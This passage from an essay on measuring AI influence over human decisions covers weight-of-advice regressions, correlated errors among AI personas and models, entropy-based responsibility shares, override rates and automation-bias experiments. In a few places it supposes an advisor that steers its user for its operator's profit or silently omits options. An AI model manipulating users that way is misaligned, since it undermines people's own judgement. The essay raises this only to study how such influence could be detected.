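Their version is a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average weight people give the advice and how much that weight varies across people and across questions. The regression does not divide by the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice, so researchers can keep the rounds in which the two are equal. They can also add a term for each additional advisor.

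A simpler version shows why the results can differ from an average of ratios. If there is one advisor and the two weights must add up to 1, the best-fitting weight on the advice is:

w₁ = Σ (advice − first)(final − first) / Σ (advice − first)²

The regression estimate is an average of the separate weights of advice, in which each round counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the advice and the person's first guess. Suppose Mara ignores advice that is 10 away from her guess, and moves 70 towards advice that is 100 away. Her separate weights are 0 and 0.7, which average 0.35. The regression gives 7,000/10,100, or 0.69, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first.

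The difference is large in real data. Liu and Sinchaisri calculated both figures for the same experiment:

| Label on the advice | Average weight of advice | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The city's system has the lowest weight on one measure and the highest on the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its regression weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79, so neither ranking is very reliable. But a rule that flagged any advisor with a weight above one half would flag all three in one column and none in the other. Both measures are reasonable. The average describes a typical round, while the regression gives more importance to rounds where the person and the advisor were far apart. Someone worried about autonomy might prefer the regression, since adopting advice close to one's own view changes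 little.

Regression does not help if the AI has already shaped the first estimate. Suppose Mara would have guessed that rent abroad was 1,000 euros a month, but a conversation with the AI in spring moved her to 1,300. This week she gives 1,300 as her first estimate, the AI says 1,400, and she settles on 1,320. The weight of advice is 20/100, or 0.2. Measured from her original guess, it is 320/400, or 0.8. If she had stayed at 1,300 this week, the weight of advice would be zero, although the AI had already moved her by 300 euros.

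*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found such carry-over in people who discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote their own advice. The researchers compared each person's text with the model's messages to that person and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. People's advice picked up language from their own conversation. If one of them had then entered a judge-advisor experiment on that dilemma, their "first estimate" would have been partly the model's.

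A researcher can avoid this by recording first estimates before anyone talks to an AI, or by randomly assigning some people to have no AI. Nobody can do either for Mara's past year. A control group without advice would also show how much people revise their estimates just from getting a second look. Liu and Sinchaisri had no such group, so some of the movement they measured may have come from the second look rather than the advice.

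### Several advisors and the Moot app

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran rounds in which people saw recommendations from both the city's system and the personal AI. The regression gave a weight of 0.35 to the person's own first forecast, 0.37 to the city's system and 0.28 to the personal AI. Counted separately, no input is far ahead of the others. Counted together, the AIs account for 65 per cent. (The researchers had written both recommendations themselves, so in another sense the two AIs were one source.)

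The same question comes up with Moot, an app in which five AI personas (the General, the Sage, the Skeptic, the Diplomat and the Architect) debate a user's dilemma and vote on it. The App Store listing compares using them to "asking five mentors for help". *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) presents Moot as an example of companies making money from people's urge to outsource decisions. If Mara puts her job offer to Moot and four personas vote for accepting, she has to work out whether to count those votes as four opinions or as one.

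Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose n advisors are equally accurate, and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the advisors always go wrong together. The variance of their average answer is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one advisor's answer. For m independent advisors it would be 1/m times. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent advisors:

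effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five personas with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.19, independent advisors. Adding a sixth raises the figure only to 1.20. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that any number of voters with correlation r are equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones, so the limit here is 1.25. Studio 42's *Moot* sells additional advisors for $2.99 each and a "Council Seat Expansion" for $4.99.

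The 0.8 is an illustration, since the listing does not name the language model behind the personas. One reviewer complained that using the app was like talking to ChatGPT and that the personas regularly voted against the side they had argued for. The developer agreed that the personalities needed to be more distinct and that the voting needed fixing. A second reviewer reported that every vote was 3 to 2. Five independent advisors who are each right 70 per cent of the time would split 3 to 2 on only about 44 per cent of questions. If that reviewer's experience is typical, the splits probably reflect the design of the personas more than the difficulty of the questions.

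Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a similar arrangement. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all personas running on GPT-5.5 Chat, debated for two rounds and then voted on whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The correlations between their errors were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86, which by the formula makes the three personas worth about 1.3 independent judges. The skeptic added some diversity on the harder tasks, but the advocate and the expert made mostly the same mistakes and could outvote it. The second round of debate typically added little new.

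Unlike Ji's task, Moot's dilemmas often have no correct answer, and a persona may help by raising something the user had not considered. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that giving language models personas substantially increased the range of opinions they produced, in all seven models tested. Having a broad set of personas mattered more than describing each one in detail. If the Skeptic asks whether Mara could negotiate a trial posting, the question is useful even though the same model wrote the General's speech. But if all five personas then vote to accept, their agreement gives her little more evidence than one vote would.

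### Whether different models are independent

Asking models from different companies might help Mara, but the evidence suggests that it helps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, so a user who picks the best model from each company may be picking the models whose errors are most alike.

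Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

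| Panel | Members | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji: personas on one model | 3 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models with various prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Zhang: models from three companies | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The third row comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops. Its 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so switching to another family helped more than writing another prompt. The panel outperformed every individual judge, even though it had only 2.6 effective votes.

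The last row shows the most extreme result. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three recommended either buying or selling the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97 per cent of the time, so they were nearly always right or wrong together. The figure probably overstates how similar the models are, because it leaves out "hold" recommendations and covers only cases in which all three recommended buying or selling. More than a quarter of all DeepSeek's recommendations were to sell.

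Majority votes can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a user would not have known which answer was right.

People's errors are also correlated. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. At those correlations, five people would count as about 3.0 to 3.8, still far more than five personas would. Real mentors who know each other might count as fewer.

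Correlation matters most when the advisors all agree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to the user whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. If K independent advisors are each right with probability p, and q is 1 − p, a unanimous answer is right with probability:

1 / (1 + (q/p)ᴷ)

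When five independent advisors who are each right 70 per cent of the time all agree, their answer has a 98.6 per cent chance of being right, but that chance falls to 70 per cent if all five are repeating one advisor's answer. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the questions on which they all agreed, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent, so Mara may well take a unanimous council more seriously than she should.

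That mistake would also distort a calculated share. Suppose Mara estimates her living costs from seven figures: five from Moot's personas, one from her sister and one from her former colleague. All seven are equally accurate, the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the other two figures' errors are independent. If she takes a simple average, the AI supplies 5/7, or 71 per cent, of her estimate. The most accurate weighting would count the five personas as 1.19 independent advisors out of 3.19 and give them 37 per cent in total. An assessor who listed each persona separately would give each one 14 per cent of the simple average, the same as the sister, and would conclude that nobody dominated.

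### What counts as one source

The effective number measures how much accuracy Mara gains from another opinion. It is less suitable for deciding which opinions come from the same source, because advisors can depend on each other without making the same errors. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, the researchers calculated one recommendation from the other so that the city's AI counteracted the personal AI. If the true figure was 500 and the personal AI recommended 450, the city's AI recommended 550. The average of the two was always correct, and their errors had a correlation of −1, for which the formula gives no finite value.

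A better test for the AI share counts two advisors as one source if a single party could change both recommendations with one intervention, such as changing a model or an instruction. Moot's five personas are one source if they run on one model, because a change to that model could alter all five votes. Models from two companies are two sources, even if they usually agree. The test also stops a company from lowering its share by having another company's assistant repeat its advice, since both assistants would count as one source for that advice.

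The answer still depends on whose control the assessor is assessing. If Moot and a second app both run on the same developer's model, the developer could change the advice in both, while each app's owner could change only that app's advice. An assessor concerned about the developer should therefore count the apps as one source, but should count them as two if the concern is about the owners. A report of an AI share should name the party whose control it measures, and give the effective number separately for readers who want to know how much weight the advisors' agreement deserves.

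One could object that a single model draws on many sources. Narechania and colleagues note that AI guidance must rely on data from human experts and groups of peers. A language model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so its advice to Mara may combine what economists, recruiters and homesick expatriates have written. On this view, she gets more human experience from asking the model than from calling her sister, and a high AI share mostly reflects other people's influence.

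A model combines the work of many writers, so errors peculiar to one of them tend to cancel out. That is a good reason to expect useful advice, but a weaker reason to count the model as many sources. None of those writers decided what Mara would hear, and none could change it now, whereas the developer could change the advice for every user at once. Mara also receives a single answer. If she had asked 20 expatriates herself, she would have learned how many of them regretted moving as well as what most of them recommended. The model's answer could include that division of opinion, with links to what people on each side wrote, and Mara could read them and judge for herself. To the extent that she did, some of the influence would properly belong to those people.

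The objection also applies to human advisors, because Mara's sister got her opinions from somewhere too, and may now have got them from the same model. If she asked it before their phone call whether Mara should go, part of her advice belongs to the AI source, but an assessor who looks only at Mara's own conversations will credit that part to the sister.

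## The dairy control room and the operator's measured share

The weight of advice requires a first estimate, and people who work with machines rarely record one before acting on an indicator light or ignoring it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure the human share of such decisions by how unpredictable people's actions remain once the machine's output is known. The rest is the machine's share, so the model also computes an AI share. Douer and Meyer developed the model with weapon operators in mind and later tried it in a cheese factory.

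### Uncertainty and the human share

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. If someone accepts nine offers in ten, each acceptance carries 0.15 bits and each refusal 3.32 bits, so the entropy, which is their weighted average, is 0.47 bits.

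Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who knows Y. Let X be the person's action and Y the machine's output. Then:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

AI share = 1 − human share

The human share is 0 if the output determines the action, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the action is unrelated to the output.

In the numerical model, Mara accepts a job only when both the AI's recommendation and her own leaning favour it. She accepts 45 per cent of the time, so her decision has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Half the time the AI recommends declining and she always declines, which leaves no uncertainty. The other half of the time it recommends accepting and she accepts nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.2345 bits, so the human share is 0.2345/0.993, or 24 per cent, and the AI share is 76 per cent.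 If the frequencies are swapped, the AI recommends accepting 90 per cent of the time and Mara accepts half of those jobs. The average remaining entropy is then 0.9 bits, and the AI share drops to 9 per cent. The entropy share therefore depends on the frequencies, as the variance share does.

The result also depends on whether the assessor starts with Mara's leaning or the AI's advice. If the assessor first subtracts the uncertainty that Mara's leaning explains and credits the AI with the rest, the AI's share is 90.7 per cent instead of 76.4. The 14.3-point difference comes from the combination of leaning and advice, and Douer and Meyer's formula includes it in the person's share.

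Mara's share also includes everything else the machine cannot predict, such as moods and slips. If she ignored the advice and flipped a coin, her share would be 100 per cent.

### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors. A rectangle appeared on the screen, and the student had to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of the same item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

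Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half saw easier ones. Each student worked with two machines, one that judged 69 per cent of items correctly and one that judged 87 per cent. Douer and Meyer predicted the human share for a perfectly rational player, then calculated the actual share from the last 50 of each student's 100 trials with each machine. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

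| Student's task | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest error is in the second row, where students with poor information kept far more of the decision than they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Their human share was high because they overrated their eyesight, so a low AI share isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

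In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two machines that were equally good at telling items apart but were set to different priorities. One gave so much weight to catching defects that it also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. As the model predicts, the students relied on this machine much less. The human share was 85 per cent with it (predicted: 73) and 43 per cent with the machine whose priorities matched the students' own (predicted: 12). The students could discover the mismatch because they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Steered Mara gets no such feedback about her advisor, whose operator profits from her visits.

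Predicted and measured shares had a strong correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, which shows that they rise and fall together but not that their values are close. In the second row, the predicted AI share was 88 per cent and the measured share was 54 per cent, so an alarm set to go off above 80 per cent would have gone off for the predicted share but not for the measured one.

The students' sense of their own contribution also followed the measured share closely, with a correlation of 0.94. But when Douer and Meyer analysed these ratings, they found that the students' opinion of the machine mattered more than what the students had actually contributed. People who say that an AI made most of a decision may partly be saying that they think the AI is good.

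### The milk container

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a dairy in Israel. The plant has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit in one of the sensors triggers an alert for a container that still holds milk. Pressing the button then ruins the milk, and about five minutes later green cheese comes down the production line.

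An operator who doubts an alert can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes. Operators often remember when they last filled a container, and they estimate that they would know its state without help 90 per cent of the time. But each container produces 4.8 genuine alerts a day, so only about one alert in 3,900 is false. Even if the operator believes there is still milk inside when an alert arrives, the container is empty 99.8 per cent of the time.

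Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless inspection costs 750. For an operator who doubts the alert, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for climbing the ladder to inspect. Inspection would cost less only if the operator's memory were right about 99.8 per cent of the time, so the best policy is to obey every alert. An operator who does so always acts as the sensor indicates, which leaves no uncertainty about the operator's action and makes the human share zero.

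Douer and colleagues then gave five of the dairy's staff three stories about an operator and asked how responsible he was for the loss, from 0 to 100 per cent.

- In the first, he obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres. The control-room operator who answered the questionnaire rated his responsibility as low. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings.
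- In the second, the loss was 400 litres, and the container had been filled hours earlier, so the alert was more plausible. The supervisor and the two managers now held him only partly responsible. The production worker still blamed him entirely.
- In the third, he doubted a genuine alert, checked, and delayed production by 15 minutes. Most of the staff approved of the check, although the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held him responsible for the delay.

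The supervisor and the managers complained that in the first story the operator should have consulted the supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. The model does not include this option. If a call to the supervisor would settle the matter, it is worth up to 11 shekels to an operator who has doubts, but only about 1.3 shekels on an average alert. Their complaint is therefore reasonable only if the operator had grounds for suspicion, and none appear in the story.

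Five people are too few to establish how managers judge operators, and Douer and colleagues call the ratings anecdotal, but their direction matches other evidence. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* includes a bank-hacking story in which the AI asked only for money, and participants gave the person an average causal rating of 92 and the AI 25. That person chose the crime himself, whereas the dairy operator only pressed the button the alert called for, but observers in both cases attributed the outcome mostly to the human.

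### Whether zero is a false alarm

The dairy case is the clearest false alarm for the proposed marker. The AI share is 100 per cent, but under most accounts of autonomy, nothing the operator has done counts against him. He wants to keep the milk from spoiling, knows how reliable the sensors are and can explain why he obeys them. Nobody has deceived him, and his deference is justified under Raz's theory.

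The result also isn't an anomaly. In Douer and Meyer's model, the human share falls steadily as the machine improves, if the operator is rational and has the same priorities. In their main numerical example, it drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and it is close to zero beyond three times. If AI advisors keep improving, sensible users' AI shares should rise towards 100 per cent whether or not anyone is losing autonomy.

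A defender of the marker could accept that the operator lacks autonomy about flushing containers. Douer and colleagues compare him to a physical part that converts indications into actions. But the comparison ignores how he would behave if the sensors got worse. If one alert in 60 were false, an operator with doubts should climb the ladder, and a competent one would start doing so. The students in the laboratory did change their behaviour when the machine changed. While the sensors stay reliable, entropy cannot capture the operator's readiness to change his behaviour, because it measures only variation that actually occurs.

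A better defence is to treat a share as a warning sign only when it is higher than it ought to be. The excess can be calculated from the model, which predicts what a rational person would do and measures what people actually do. The dairy operator's excess is zero, which removes the false alarm, and the students in the second row of the table gave the machine too little weight.

To calculate the excess, someone has to know the right answer. At the dairy, Douer and colleagues could look up the fault rate and the price of milk. For Mara's move, they would need to know how often the advisor is right about what suits her and how much she minds being wrong in either direction, and this is largely what she is trying to work out. The excess also measures poor judgement more than lost autonomy. A person who freely chooses to trust a mediocre advisor can show an excess, while Steered Mara shows none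 if the advisor that manipulates her happens to give excellent advice.

One could instead restrict the marker to decisions that express a person's values, which would exclude decisions about milk containers. That seems sensible, but the results would then depend mostly on someone's judgment about which decisions qualify. Mara's choice of country presumably would, but her choice of travel pass probably would not.

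### Single decisions and tired operators

Entropy describes a pattern over many occasions, so it doesn't fit a one-time decision like Mara's move abroad. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that their original measure can't be computed for a single past event and offer two replacements.

The first compares three probability estimates: one based only on the machine's output, one based only on what the person observed, and one that combines both correctly. The human share is the distance from the combined estimate to the machine's estimate, divided by the sum of its distances to the machine's and the person's. In one example, a machine reports a signal, which makes a signal 72 per cent likely. The person's observation alone would make it 1 per cent likely, and combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent. On a standard scale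 for comparing probabilities, the combined estimate is 0.58 from the machine's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the human share is 0.58/0.74, or about 79 per cent. The person had the better evidence on this occasion, although the machine is generally the better detector.

The second measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was. The score is e raised to the expected value of that action, divided by e raised to the expected value of the best available action, so the best action scores 1. In the example, the person rejected the signal, which turned out to be real, but rejecting it still scores 1 because that action had the highest expected value at the time.

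Scoring both would help with the dairy, where an operator who obeys an ordinary alert contributes little information but acts entirely reasonably. However, the second score depends on the units used for the stakes. In the example, accepting the signal was worth 16 units less than rejecting it, which gives a score of almost zero. In units a hundred times larger, the difference becomes 0.16 and the score rises to 0.85. An assessor could therefore make a foolish choice look reasonable by switching from cents to euros.

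For Mara, the first measure has the same problem as the weight of advice, because it requires an estimate based only on what she knew without the advisor. In the worked examples, the person and the machine observe unrelated things.

In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) model decisions made as conditions change. They find that a machine must be very accurate to have much influence, but even a very accurate one is unlikely to sway a person who is also good at the task. A small decline in the person's ability, for example from fatigue, can therefore sharply change the machine's influence. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff". If something similar holds for advice, the same message could dominate Mara's decision at midnight but hardly affect it the next morning.

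A separate line of work counts the options one party takes away from another. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) develops such a measure for situations like traffic, where one road user's movement can leave another with fewer places to go. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the approach to groups. Nobody seems to have adapted it to advice, but it would suit the advisor that never mentions a six-month trial posting, an omission that an entropy share misses. It would be harder to apply there than in traffic, where a blocked lane is visible, because an assessor would have to work out which options Mara would otherwise have thought of.

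### When the person and the advisor share information

Suppose Mara leans towards accepting half of all jobs and always follows her leaning. The advisor has learned her tastes and recommends what she already wants nine times in ten, but she never reads its messages. Someone who knows the recommendation can still predict her choice with 90 per cent accuracy, which reduces the uncertainty about it from 1 bit to 0.47. The entropy formula therefore gives the AI a share of 53 per cent, even though it has no influence on her choice.

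The error arises because entropy measures association, and two things can be associated without either affecting the other. A researcher could correct it by intervening to replace the recommendations with coin flips. Mara's choices would then be unrelated to the recommendations, and the AI share would fall to zero. Records of ordinary use include no such intervention, and the error grows every month if the advisor adapts to its user.

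Artificial life researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to measure autonomy, or how far a system determines its own future rather than having it determined from outside. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed measuring how much a system's present state helps predict its next state when the whole history of its environment is already known. A thermometer scores zero, because the room's temperature alone predicts its reading. Anil Seth's 2010 measure, G-autonomy, applies much the same idea to time series. It tests whether a variable's own past improves predictions of its future beyond what outside variables provide.

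These measures have one advantage over Douer and Meyer's. A person who decides by coin flip no longer scores as fully self-determining, because yesterday's flip doesn't help predict today's.

But Ay and colleagues say their measure works well only if the system cannot influence its environment. If the system controls the environment completely, they recommend leaving the environment out of the calculation. The choice matters a great deal for an advisor that echoes its user. Suppose Mara's opinion about moving stays the same from one day to the next with a probability of 0.9, and every morning the advisor repeats what she thought the day before. Her opinion yesterday carries 0.53 bits of information about her opinion today, but it adds nothing for someone who has already read the advisor's message. Her autonomy is therefore zero if the calculation treats the advisor's messages as known and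 0.53 bits if it leaves them out. Real conversations fall between no influence and complete control, because Mara influences what the advisor tells her and its answers influence what she asks next.

The result also depends on how much of the history the assessor includes. After a year of steering, Mara's new ambitions may persist without further prompting. An assessor who includes only this week's messages will find that her own past largely governs her, but may be able to predict those ambitions from what the advisor wrote if the whole year is included.

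Even a correct score would not measure autonomy in the philosophers' sense. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) reports a close relationship between memory and the kind of autonomy the score measures, but much of what persists in people is unwelcome. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could score well if yesterday's craving predicts today's. If someone drops a plan because their rent has doubled, they could score badly because the change came from outside.

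### Override rates

All these measures need probabilities that few people could supply for their own lives. The override rate, the proportion of an AI's recommendations that a person rejects, is much easier to obtain. In the RAND interview of June 2026, Boudreaux suggests watching it along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. He stresses the trend over time more than the current level. The rate isn't among the three metrics in Moon and Boudreaux's formal model, which concern groups, so the case for using it as a warning sign rests on its plausibility.

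In Mara's numerical model, the override rate falls as the AI's entropy share rises. She rejects 45 recommendations in 100 when the AI share is 9 per cent, and 5 in 100 when it is 76 per cent. But the two measures can also give opposite results. A teenager who always does the opposite of what an advisor recommends has an override rate of 100 per cent, yet the AI share is also 100 per cent because the advice predicts his every action. The entropy share seems the better measure in this case, because anyone who noticed the pattern could steer him.

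A high rate may also have nothing to do with independent thought. Douer and Meyer describe intensive care units in which so many alarms need no response that staff develop "alarm fatigue". A nurse who silences the tenth alarm of the hour without looking has overridden the machine but used little judgement.

An override rate can fall for several reasons. If Mara rejected one recommendation in five last spring and now rejects one in twenty, the advisor may have become more accurate, she may have stopped checking, or the advisor may have learned to recommend what she was going to do anyway. The rate also doesn't measure agenda control, which Boudreaux considers the subtlest danger. If the advisor leaves out an option Mara has never heard of, she can't override the omission.

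If the advice's error rate is known, a rejection rate below it shows the minimum amount of bad advice a person followed. Suppose 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong for Mara and she rejects only 2. Even if both rejections were correct, she followed 8 bad recommendations. The same calculation gives little cause for concern about the dairy operator, who never overrides an alert but follows a false one only about once in 3,900. To apply it to a conversational advisor, a researcher has to know which pieces of advice were wrong, and the surest way is to plant wrong advice.

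## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

If an advisor tells Mara that the capital of Australia is Canberra and she writes "Canberra", nobody can tell whether she followed the advice or already knew. The advice is a more likely cause if it tells her "Sydney" and she writes that, but some people make that mistake unaided. Experimenters therefore randomly choose who receives the wrong answer. The effect of the advice is the difference in how often people write "Sydney" between those who received the wrong answer and those who didn't.

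These experiments measure the advisor's effect relative to a stated baseline, not its share of the causes of a decision. But because the advisor's mistakes are random, it can't just be repeating the user's own views, so the method avoids the error that inflated the entropy share.

### Flight gauges and mammograms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's prompts even when other available evidence contradicts them. In the best-known early experiment, which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that prompted them to respond. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the results for two kinds of error:

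- **Omission errors:** failing to respond to an event because the aid gave no prompt. On six such events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average (41 per cent). Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent).
- **Commission errors:** following a wrong prompt that the gauges or map contradicted. Students did this on 3.92 of six occasions (65 per cent). Only one student never did.

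Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its prompts were right 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. So they followed the aid over instruments they knew to be better, even though they didn't rate it especially highly.

An experiment like this could also detect the influence of an advisor that never mentions a six-month trial posting. Researchers would compare how often people think of such a posting with and without the advisor.

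Professional pilots made a similar mistake in a simulator. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message from the computer. Afterwards they said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. They had broken a rule they accepted, which is closer to what Frankfurt and Dworkin mean by a failure of self-government than any measure of how much the computer contributed to the decision.

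Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the bias weak when a person follows a wrong prompt without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when she knows of the evidence and follows the prompt anyway. They treat the weak form as negligence but argue that the strong form interferes with autonomy, because the person gives the system's output more authority than her own judgement. Counting errors does not separate the two forms, since a student who never glanced at the gauges and one who saw but disbelieved them each make one commission error.

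Wrong advice also sways doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

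| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped but didn't fully protect anyone. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much worse a wrong suggestion is than none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures describe how doctors respond to supposed AI advice rather than how a real product performs.

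People can also follow wrong advice after judging a case correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists rated an image and then chose a treatment plan. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they rated correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose the plan that fitted the estimate. In these cases, asking the trainees only about the image would not have revealed the AI's influence on their choice of treatment.

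### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested people who could consult a chatbot while they reasoned. Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking about the task.

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. A puzzle of this type might say that a pan and its lid cost €110 together and that the pan costs €100 more than the lid. Many people first think the lid costs €10, but it costs €5. Some participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, built into their questionnaire. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.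 These participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot and whether to follow its advice.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer incorrectly.

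The 79.8 per cent overstates the effect of wrong advice, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, although participants opened the chat for only 52.8 per cent of the puzzles where it would give wrong advice. If the chatbot made no difference when they left it closed, it led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3/0.528). In most of the other cases where participants gave its wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without it.

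By the same calculation, right advice added about 46 correct answers per 100 consultations. For the same people and the same chatbot, the advice therefore made a difference of 27 points if we compare wrong advice with none, 46 if we compare right advice with none, and 73 if we compare right advice with wrong.

Shaw and Nave also pooled their data from 1,372 people and classified every consultation in which the chatbot was wrong. They count 73.2 per cent as surrender, because the participant gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7 per cent as offloading, because the participant rejected it and answered correctly. In the rest, the participant rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. The data don't fully support these labels, because someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who had already thought of €10 and wanted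 confirmation. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since right and wrong advice together raised their accuracy from about 46 to 51 per cent. But their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as sure when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. Asking Mara how certain she feels is therefore unlikely to reveal whether she received bad advice.

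The second experiment, with 485 people, limited half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell, but there was no reliable sign that the time limit changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

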